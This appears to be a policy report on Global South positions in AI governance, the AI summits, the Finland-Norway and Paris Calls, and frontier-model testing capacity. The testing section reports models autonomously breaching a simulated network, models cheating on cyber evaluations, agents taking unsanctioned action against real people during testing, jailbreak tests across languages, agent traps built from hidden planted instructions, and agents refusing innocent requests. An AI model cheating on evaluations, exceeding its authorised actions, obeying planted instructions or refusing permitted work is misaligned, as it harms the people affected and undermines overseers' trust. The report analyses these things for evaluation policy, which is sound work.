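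Countries in similar positions also disagree. Nigeria and Pakistan are both large, fairly poor countries without a frontier developer, yet Nigeria complained of paranoia and Pakistan wanted humans to limit AI's speed. In Geneva, Argentina's neighbour Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, as did Australia and the European Union. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights. Neither did Japan's or Türkiye's, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Countries that don't mention human rights may still want binding rules. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked in September for a UN convention on AI.

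Ties to Washington are not a much better guide to what these countries ask for. In June 2026, Argentina, Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, Tanner and colleagues report. Within weeks, Costa Rica was proposing common testing methods at the UN and El Salvador was co-chairing the meeting, while Argentina promised in September not to regulate AI in advance.

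Capacity seems to affect what governments want in addition to the rules. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and DR Congo for a capacity-building fund. In September, Finland and Norway, which are rich but have no leading frontier developer, launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards. According to Norway's government, 22 leaders supported it at the start. Governments that already have universities, power grids and regulators can ask for safety measures alone, while poorer ones also have to ask for the means to carry them out.

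This evidence is thin. Jahangir and Hendrix chose short passages from long speeches, and a country's silence on testing in one passage does not show that it opposes testing. The setting mattered too. Dar spoke at a meeting about security, where risk was the subject, while most of the others addressed the General Assembly on topics ranging from war to debt. Governments also give up nothing by making a speech. Pakistan has not had to give up a model or a data centre for the limits it supports, and Argentina has not had to turn down money for its principles.

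### Is safety a rich-country concern?

Some argue that safety is a concern for rich countries, because a country short of doctors and teachers may lose more from a year's delay in useful AI than a country with plenty of both. If its government must also pay for inspectors and laboratories, safety rules can look like a luxury.

Danish (2026) describes a dilemma for these governments in *AI and the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, a think tank that belongs to developing countries. Governments that move too fast on AI expose their people to known and unknown risks, while those that move too slowly miss the gains in productivity and fall further behind. Danish recommends combining broad rules for risks common to all uses of AI with stricter rules for particular industries, which each country would adjust to its own needs. Danish also wants developing countries to lead in international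 talks. This position accepts safeguards but would be hard to reconcile with a single detailed rulebook for all countries.

Public attitudes in the South could also make it harder to win support for safety rules. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, state that public trust in AI is already high across the Global Majority, although they give no figures. A government whose voters trust AI may lose more support if it slows AI down. But people can trust a technology and still want it to be safe, as most airline passengers do.

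Wiaterek and colleagues argue that countries don't have to choose between safety and development, because people adopt technology they trust and investors prefer countries with clear and stable rules. Their main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, whose strong security and institutional backing reassured users. They also contrast the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which includes safety standards when it helps countries with nuclear technology. They blame failures like Bataan on neglect of local risks, such as natural hazards and a shortage of engineers.

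These examples show that safety can help adoption, but not how often it does. M-PESA was also a cheap and easy way to send money, and many people might have used it even if it had been less secure. The article also gives inconsistent figures for the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021. It puts the cost at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but Africa's GDP is in the trillions of dollars, so $4.12 billion is well under 1% of it.

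Costa Rica is the stronger example. In 2022, criminals attacked more than 20 of its government agencies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. The government declared a national emergency, and Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost at about 2.4% of annual GDP. For a country that has been through this, protection against AI-assisted attacks is a development policy. The experience may also help explain why Costa Rica brought a list of safety measures to Geneva four years later, although it does not make that connection in the transcript.

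The argument that safety enables adoption works best for measures that protect a country's own users, such as secure software, tests in local languages and prompt warnings of incidents, and is weaker for limits on training frontier models. A hospital in Dhaka gains directly from a test that catches dangerous mistakes in Bengali. A pause in training might make the whole world safer, but it would also delay better models for that hospital, and local patients would not see the benefit. The AI powers can therefore infer little from Bangladesh's support for protective measures about whether it would support limits on training.

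Some critics in the South think their governments are too eager for AI. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, object to the assumption in Geneva that more access is always good. They call AI "a brittle and risky technology", ask who profits from its spread, and want mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits on what companies and governments can do. The Global South Alliance, which has called for red lines, is on the same side of the debate. On this question, campaigners in the South may agree more with safety researchers in London than with the ministers who represent their own countries at the UN.

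## Did wider participation weaken the AI summits' safety commitments?

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023. The number of countries endorsing the declarations has roughly tripled, while references to safety have disappeared. Wider participation probably explains only a small part of their disappearance. The hosts had different priorities, and the United States turned against international AI rules during this period.

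Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. France followed in Paris in February 2025, and India in New Delhi a year later. Each summit produced a voluntary declaration. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's.

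| Summit | Signatories | Low- and middle-income share | Safety | Capacity | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 10 of 28 (36%) | Joint work on frontier risks; a separate deal on testing by states | Support in principle for developing countries | Safety institutes, a scientific report, more summits |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | More safety institutes and joint research; separate pledges from 16 companies | The aim of narrowing digital divides | An international network of institutes |
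| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 18 of 58 (31%) | A "global reflection" that includes safety | A platform for public-interest AI | Observatories on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | 41 of 90 (46%) | Security, voluntary industry measures, shared testing tools | A charter on access, shared examples, skills guidance | A summit in Geneva in 2027 |

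The income shares for all four summits use the World Bank's July 2025 income groups. They leave out organisations such as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). China counts as middle-income, though it is close to the top of that group.

Word counts are a crude measure, because governments can mention safety repeatedly without promising anything. But the commitments themselves changed in the same direction. At Bletchley, a group of governments and companies agreed, separately from the declaration, that states would test next-generation models before release. China signed the declaration but did not join this agreement. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

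In Paris, governments recognised only the need for a global reflection on AI governance, covering safety alongside subjects such as sustainable development, innovation and human rights (AI Action Summit, 2025). In New Delhi, the signatories recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, but did not ask developers to test models or governments to report incidents (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

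### How many signed in New Delhi?

Published counts for New Delhi range from 86 to 92, and most are correct for a particular date and method of counting. On 21 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the EU and IFAD. Some reports, including Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), counted all 88 as countries.

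IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations. The figure of 89 can refer to all signatories or only to countries. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) lists 89 signatories, of which 87 are countries, because it includes Bangladesh but not yet Costa Rica or Guatemala. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports 89 countries and the EU, which is correct for 24 February except that it omits IFAD.

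Colombia joined later, so the ministry's latest list has 92 signatories, of which 90 are countries and two are organisations. Singh and colleagues' table has 92 countries plus the two organisations, so it counts the organisations twice.

Even this long list has large gaps. Of the eight Southern governments whose September speeches at the UN differed widely, only India and Bangladesh endorsed the declaration. Argentina, Barbados, DR Congo, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa did not endorse it.

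### From safety to access and impact

India set out to hold a different kind of summit, with the themes of people, planet and progress. Its seven working groups covered subjects such as skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources, and one dealt with "Safe and Trusted AI". That group's chair, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, defends the change of emphasis in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026).

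Ravindran argues that existential risk is the wrong place to start in countries that could use AI to improve basic health care, schools and public services. He would encourage deployment and work out the necessary safeguards as it happens. As an illustration, he imagines telling such countries about a 0.0001% existential risk. His argument depends heavily on that number. A 1% risk would be 10,000 times larger, and people in poor countries would have as much reason as anyone to hear about it first.

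He also says that more than 60% of the summit's events contributed to safe AI. That figure includes sessions on access and cross-border collaboration, so it overstates how much of the summit was about safety in the Bletchley sense. Some sessions clearly were about safety in that sense, and Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes one on how developing economies could influence safety rules for frontier AI.

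The working group's main product was the Trusted AI Commons, an open collection of technical resources for countries that cannot afford to develop their own. It is meant to hold benchmarks, auditing tools and methods for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, reports that 22 countries and UNICEF endorsed the Commons. The countries include Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. India provides a small secretariat, and a steering group meets twice a year.

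The Commons did not attract enough money for development work, according to Ravindran, so for now it can only collect and publicise what others have made. Members of the Global Partnership on AI, which works through the OECD, plan to call for more open-source tools and to contribute to the Commons, according to the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026).

Ravindran's group also wrote a guidance note listing the issues a national AI policy should address, including capacity-building and access to compute as well as regulation. Another group produced the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for wider access to basic AI resources.

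A third initiative, the Global AI Impact Commons, collects successful uses of AI and records the money, staff and technology each one needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms. Singh and colleagues report that African courts are now piloting it, helped by a shared history of common law. A justice ministry could use such an entry to decide whether to try the tool, but not to find out whether the model behind it is dangerous.

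Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Ravindran says two other companies declined to sign. The language tests are a safety measure, but the companies promised nothing like the Seoul pledge to hold back models that are too dangerous.

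The Trusted AI Commons seems to have begun as the "AI Safety Commons". Singh and colleagues report that the working group proposed a shared repository by that name for testing, evaluating and deploying AI systems in the Global South. On 9 December 2025, the Press Information Bureau's *Chennai to Host Key Pre-Summit Event on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) still used the word "safety" for the preparations. By 10 February, the draft circulated as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) used the name "Trusted AI Commons".

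The change of name probably had little effect on the platform itself, because both versions centre on shared tools for testing. But the declaration never uses the word "safety", which the old name would have included. Ravindran prefers "trust" because it covers both whether AI is safe and whether people see it as safe. The danger is that a government or company could raise trust without making anything safer.

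### Praise and criticism

Singh and colleagues at the think tank Carnegie India see the summit as proof that a country in the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. They expect later hosts to find it hard to drop the subjects that India introduced. CPPR approves of the summit because officials in Nigeria or Tanzania could use the shared benchmarks to check whether an AI system they want to buy treats people fairly.

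CPPR warns that the Commons may achieve little unless countries agree to audit the systems they actually deploy. It also objects that political leaders and technology executives had prominent platforms in New Delhi while civil society had no equivalent, and it quotes Amnesty International's complaint that AI summits have produced "soft governance instruments" instead of meaningful action. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* makes the same criticism about civil society and adds that governments are building critical infrastructure on closed AI systems that they cannot audit.

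Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Kak took the US signature as a sign that the AI industry approved of the agenda.

Some sympathetic observers were disappointed too. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means*, written by long-time supporters of open-source technology, praises the declaration's goals but finds no concrete commitments to open-source AI. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people had hoped for a way to stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits. The summit produced large investment announcements but few binding commitments.

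These critics mostly blame companies and the governments close to them for the weak text. None of them blames the poorer countries that joined.

### Did more members mean weaker text?

More members could plausibly weaken a declaration. If every signatory has to accept the same words, the most reluctant one sets the limit. Suppose, using invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, that the strongest text Kenya would sign is a 7, India a 5 and the United States a 2. A declaration all three sign can then be no stronger than 2. Leaving out Kenya would not change that limit, but leaving out the United States would raise it to 5. Which countries sign can therefore matter more than how many do.

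Some evidence suggests that India accepted weaker commitments in exchange for wider participation. Ravindran says almost none of the countries behind the guidance note would have supported a prescriptive version. India's government also delayed the declaration by a day to get as many signatures as possible.

Neither fact shows that poorer countries were the reluctant ones. Ravindran's co-chairs came from Brazil and Japan, and he says all three agreed from the start that regulation should not stifle the adoption of AI. The extra day did not weaken the text either, because the draft of 10 February was already almost identical to the final version. But that draft was a revision, so earlier bargaining may have removed stronger language.

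The income mix of the signatories makes it hard to argue that wider participation simply diluted the safety commitments. Low- and middle-income countries were 36% of the signatories at Bletchley and 31% in Paris, yet references to safety fell from 15 to 6. Between Bletchley and Seoul, the number of countries fell from 28 to 10, but the number of references hardly changed. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the EU also signed a second statement agreeing to work on thresholds for severe AI risks.

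The United States and Britain, two of the most important AI countries, changed their policies a great deal over the same period. Both had signed at Bletchley and in Seoul but refused to sign in Paris. The US vice president, J.D. Vance, warned there against "excessive regulation", while the British government cited the national interest, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. Unlike the United States, Britain rejected the text partly because it found it too weak. Singh and colleagues quote its complaint that the statement was unclear on global governance and did too little about national security.

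Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments were therefore moving away from the word "safety" well before India dropped it.

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration even though the White House's Michael Kratsios told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept cooperation that is voluntary and non-binding, which is how the declaration repeatedly describes its initiatives. The day before the declaration came out, the United States and India also signed a bilateral statement promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Britain's signature is harder to explain, because the New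 Delhi text has even less on global governance than the Paris text Britain refused to sign.

The best explanation for the weak safety language is probably that the host wanted a text about development and the United States would not have signed a much stronger one on safety. Four summits are not enough to settle the question, because the host, the membership and American policy all changed together. A better test would be a summit whose host wants strong safety commitments and invites every country. The Bletchley summit came closest to this, and ten low- and middle-income countries signed its declaration.

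### The Finland-Norway Call

Two narrower texts from the autumn of 2026 put much more emphasis on safety. Finland and Norway launched the first on 21 September, shortly before the UN Security Council's meeting on frontier AI.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) names 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister of Finland signing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the total as 21 countries and the Commission, probably because it counts Finland twice.

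| Text | High-income governments | Low- and middle-income governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland-Norway Call | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates | Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye |
| Paris Call | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom | Sierra Leone |

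The leaders called for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The New Delhi declaration contains none of these proposals.

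The leaders said that stronger oversight should not make access to AI's benefits more unequal between countries. They also called on governments and regional organisations to ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". This covers the ability to check AI as well as use it, and is closer to what Costa Rica had asked for in Geneva. But the leaders did not say who would fund this, how much they would provide or by when.

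All of the 20 countries except Bahrain, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye had endorsed the New Delhi declaration seven months earlier. Signing a weak text in February was therefore a poor predictor of what a government would accept in September.

Security breaches had also changed the debate. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and the Call refers to AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. The office of one signatory, Australia's Anthony Albanese, had learned of the Medicare breach two days before the Call appeared.

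Most of the governments behind the Call also gave up little by supporting it. Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the countries with nearly all the leading developers were absent. Kenya and Finland can demand mandatory testing without imposing it on a frontier company of their own. Chesterman describes the same pattern in the talks on autonomous weapons.

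### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike the Finland-Norway Call, it has signatures from companies that develop advanced models.

The published lists differ because governments kept joining. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and says the Call is open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine governments. It omits the civil society groups and the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

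OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed Macron's Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not. China and the United States did not sign either, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository of testing methods. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. New Delhi's Commons also offers shared testing tools, but it includes none of these commitments from developers.

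The Paris Call's wording on independent testing is softer than the Finland-Norway Call's. Developers will support testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that already limits outside access could say it is complying. The companies' involvement is a likelier explanation for the softer wording than the participation of poorer countries, since the companies would have to carry out the commitments. Poorer countries make up a quarter of the countries behind the Finland-Norway Call but only a ninth of the governments behind the Paris Call, so if they weakened such texts, the Finland-Norway Call should be the softer one.

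The signatories recognised the value of classifying AI incidents consistently and sharing timely information about serious ones, including cases where developers lose control of an AI system. They also supported rapid alerts and promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. But they set no deadline for alerts and agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, so it is hard to say whether the Call would have shortened Australia's 83-day wait to hear from OpenAI. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

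The Call offers poorer countries less than the Finland-Norway text does. It mentions only that existing networks of testing bodies can make methods and results more comparable and accessible across regions. None of the five middle-income countries that backed the Finland-Norway text is on the Dutch government's list for Paris. They may have wanted more on access, or they may have had too little time or not been invited.

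### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Proposals for it so far come mostly from people involved in or watching the New Delhi summit. Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland turn "trustworthy AI" into norms that countries can follow. They also want talks on an institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that would independently audit AI models for the whole world. Developing countries and start-ups could then use evaluation tools that are now largely confined to big companies and state-backed institutes.

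Other negotiations may overlap with the Geneva summit. In March, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) looked to the UN's Global Dialogue to supply the accountability mechanisms that India's declaration lacked. The Dialogue's July session did not produce them, and only the May session remains. Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

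Ravindran hopes the Geneva summit will keep the focus on the Global South and commit more resources to carrying out what governments agree to. Funding the Trusted AI Commons would be an inexpensive way to do both. It already has a host and the support of 22 countries, but not enough money to build the tests its users lack.

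## Who can test frontier models?

Very few governments can test a frontier model before its release. The rest rely on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous and whether its developer has kept its promises. This limits how well they can enforce a safety agreement and may make them less willing to join one.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Running one can be cheap, but it is harder to get access to the model, a realistic and secure place to test it, and people who can interpret the results.

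### What does an evaluation need?

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, without human help or a planted weakness to find.

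The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that each model started with a network connection but no login, and had to take over the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. The models worked out how to attack the hardened services by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

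GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. At those median costs, the 23 successful runs would total less than $7,000, which almost any government could afford.

The range itself was much harder to produce. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. If ten people had worked on it full-time at $10,000 each per month (both figures are invented), the range would have cost $500,000, as much as nearly 3,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

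This fixed capacity also becomes outdated quickly. Now that two models succeed every time, testers can use the range to compare them only by speed and cost, and will learn little from it about stronger models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". AISI reported that its earlier range, The Last Ones, lasted until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that wants to keep testing frontier models therefore has to keep paying for new tests.

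Repeating the experiment would have required special access to the model as well as money. AISI could use GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in mid-November, before OpenAI released it and without the safeguards that normally block hacking. With the safeguards on, a tester might not know whether the model failed because it couldn't break in or because it refused to try. A ministry that buys the public version can test the safeguards, but it cannot easily find out what the model could do without them. It also needs the developer to act on its findings, since only the developer can fix a closed model.

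Specialist staff matter most for interpreting results. Zero Energy had no human or AI defenders responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An inexperienced team might have missed this error and announced that AI can break into any well-defended company, which the test did not show. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score can mislead anyone who does not read what the model did.

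An institute with a small testing budget can mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when they are given more compute. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. An institute that could afford only 10 million tokens per run would probably have concluded that the model could not complete Zero Energy.

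Testing can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI this year, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October, AISI described its security improvements and acknowledged that work remained. If this can happen at one of the world's best-resourced testing bodies, a new institute with a small budget should probably not start with dangerous hacking tests.

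### Who has this capacity?

Britain has the clearest public record of testing frontier models. AISI began work in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. It has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI and partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It has also tested several models jointly with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's parent agency, NIST, launched its own evaluation platform in July. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform grades models on data not available elsewhere. This helps because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

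Private companies have demanding tests too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in the company's main cyber suite, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the suite's most difficult "Elite" challenges, so the suite can measure further progress.

A few private evaluators now have closer access to developers than most governments do. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of the nonprofit METR had received access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors. The evaluators publish their own findings, though both companies can redact some information and OpenAI can ask for delays. None of the four is a government body or comes from the Global South.

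The main group of government testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the United States founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only low- or middle-income country. It has no members from Latin America, and neither India nor China belongs.

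Capacity varies widely even within the network. Only three members, including the European Commission's AI Office, ran the hacking tests in its 2025 exercise on AI agents, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, records that Australia drew on five outside research groups for the same exercise. If Australia needs that much outside help, few poorer countries will be able to run such tests with a small office in a ministry.

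The network mostly works on testing methods. In February 2026 its members agreed on several principles, including that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place (AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). They met again in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance on best practice, on topics such as how to choose a test and draw out a model's full abilities. The guidance is useful to a new institute, but membership does not entitle an institute to access unreleased models.

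### What can Southern institutes do now?

Kenya has so far taken part in the network's joint tests in Kiswahili (Swahili) and written ten new fraud tasks, with simulated tools to go with them, for the exercise on agents. Most of the other tasks came from existing public tests. This is real testing work, but examining an unreleased model for dangerous abilities would require far more capacity.

India has an AI safety institute, but people there disagree about whether it is enough. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced it in January 2025 as a central hub, with universities and companies taking on projects. More than a year later, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, still described the institute's tools and frameworks as under development. An opinion article in October was headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, which suggests that the writer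 did not consider the existing arrangement a real institute.

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the New Delhi summit's working group on safe AI, and Jayat Joshi called for independent checks on AI systems and different rules for different levels of access in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, published in September after a summer of incidents involving AI agents.

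India can already use AI to test its own computer systems, which is different from testing the AI itself. In July the IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said that existing models could handle 60 to 70% of the planned security testing of critical systems. The government was asking the United States for access to one of Anthropic's withheld models for more demanding tests, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). A government can use the results of such tests immediately, because it can repair its own servers without asking a developer to change anything.

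Brazil is also outside the network, and supporting the Trusted AI Commons does not let it examine a closed frontier model before release.

### Do safeguards fail more often in some languages?

The network's joint tests partly support the United Nations panel's view that safeguards are weaker in languages with little machine-readable text, but the pattern is less consistent than this view implies.

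*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts or checked machine translations of them. Singapore then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on the prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

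On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. A full set had 699 prompts, so chance would move a score of 80% by about three points either way. A ten-point gap is therefore probably not due to chance alone, although poor translation could explain part of it.

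The gap did not closely follow how much training data a language has. Results were also worse in Mandarin and Japanese than in English, although both languages have plenty of data. Against jailbreaks, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, results were worse in English than in several other languages. Kiswahili results differed between the two models by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan ministry's choice of model may matter more than the average gap between languages.

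A shortage of data showed more clearly in the quality of the answers. Those in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili contained more invented or meaningless text. The reply to one Telugu question about a man in Yokohama switched into English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. Such an answer may be harmless, but it does not show that the safeguard works, because a more fluent model might have understood the question and revealed private information.

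The test is also a weak guide to current frontier models. It covered two models that are now old, most results came from a single run, and few people checked each language. Some translated prompts kept names and references that made little sense in the new language. Vij and colleagues present the results as indicative and treat the method as the main product.

### Testing agents in nine languages

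The network's next exercise tested agents, which can take harmful actions as well as describe them. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Members translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to do something criminal. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not move real money.

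The larger, closed-weight model passed an average of 46% of the tasks, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. An agent failed a task if it did harm, but also if it refused an innocent request or could not work out how to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. Some of the low scores therefore reflect incompetence, and a more capable agent could be either safer or more dangerous.

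Agents did slightly better in English overall, but only with the larger model. There was no consistent pattern by language across the different risks. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a pass rate of 40% by about eight points either way, so the exercise could easily have missed a modest gap between languages. Translation errors also sometimes broke the tools. These results are too noisy to show that agents are equally safe in every language.

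The AI judges were less reliable in languages with less data. The stronger judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges usually erred by being too lenient. For example, they sometimes passed agents that had begun a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question.

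In the earlier language test, disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, compared with 15% in Telugu. An early summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), had singled out Telugu and Farsi. Japanese has plenty of training data, so having that data doesn't guarantee that an AI judge will do well.

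A testing body that saves money by having AI grade the answers may therefore miss failures, often in the languages that matter most to poorer countries. Kenya and India have many fluent speakers who could review the answers. Yet India's institute did not take part when the network tested models in Telugu and Hindi, two of India's largest languages. Inviting it to join such exercises would cost little and probably improve the results, even if India never got access to an unreleased model.

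### How could other governments get useful findings?

A finding is useful to a government if it could change a decision the government controls. Kenya cannot stop OpenAI from releasing a model in California, but it can decide whether a Kenyan hospital may use the model. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar advice from France's evaluation institute on testing with limited resources. The institute recommends first working out who will use a result and what would change their next step, then starting with light tests before paying for deeper ones.

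There are at least five ways to get such findings without every country building its own version of AISI's whole operation.

| Remedy | What a government must trust | Can it act on the findings? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A national institute | Its own staff, and the developer's account of which version they are testing | Yes on local languages and public services; rarely before release |
| A regional institute | The host country and the other members | Yes where members share languages or systems |
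| A shared facility | The operator's security and rules of access | Yes if it has staff who can use the facility |
| Another country's results | The other country's skill and motives | Often on general dangers, less often on local ones |
| China's pooled evaluation | China's skill and motives, and those of the other participants | Mostly on models that the pool can obtain |

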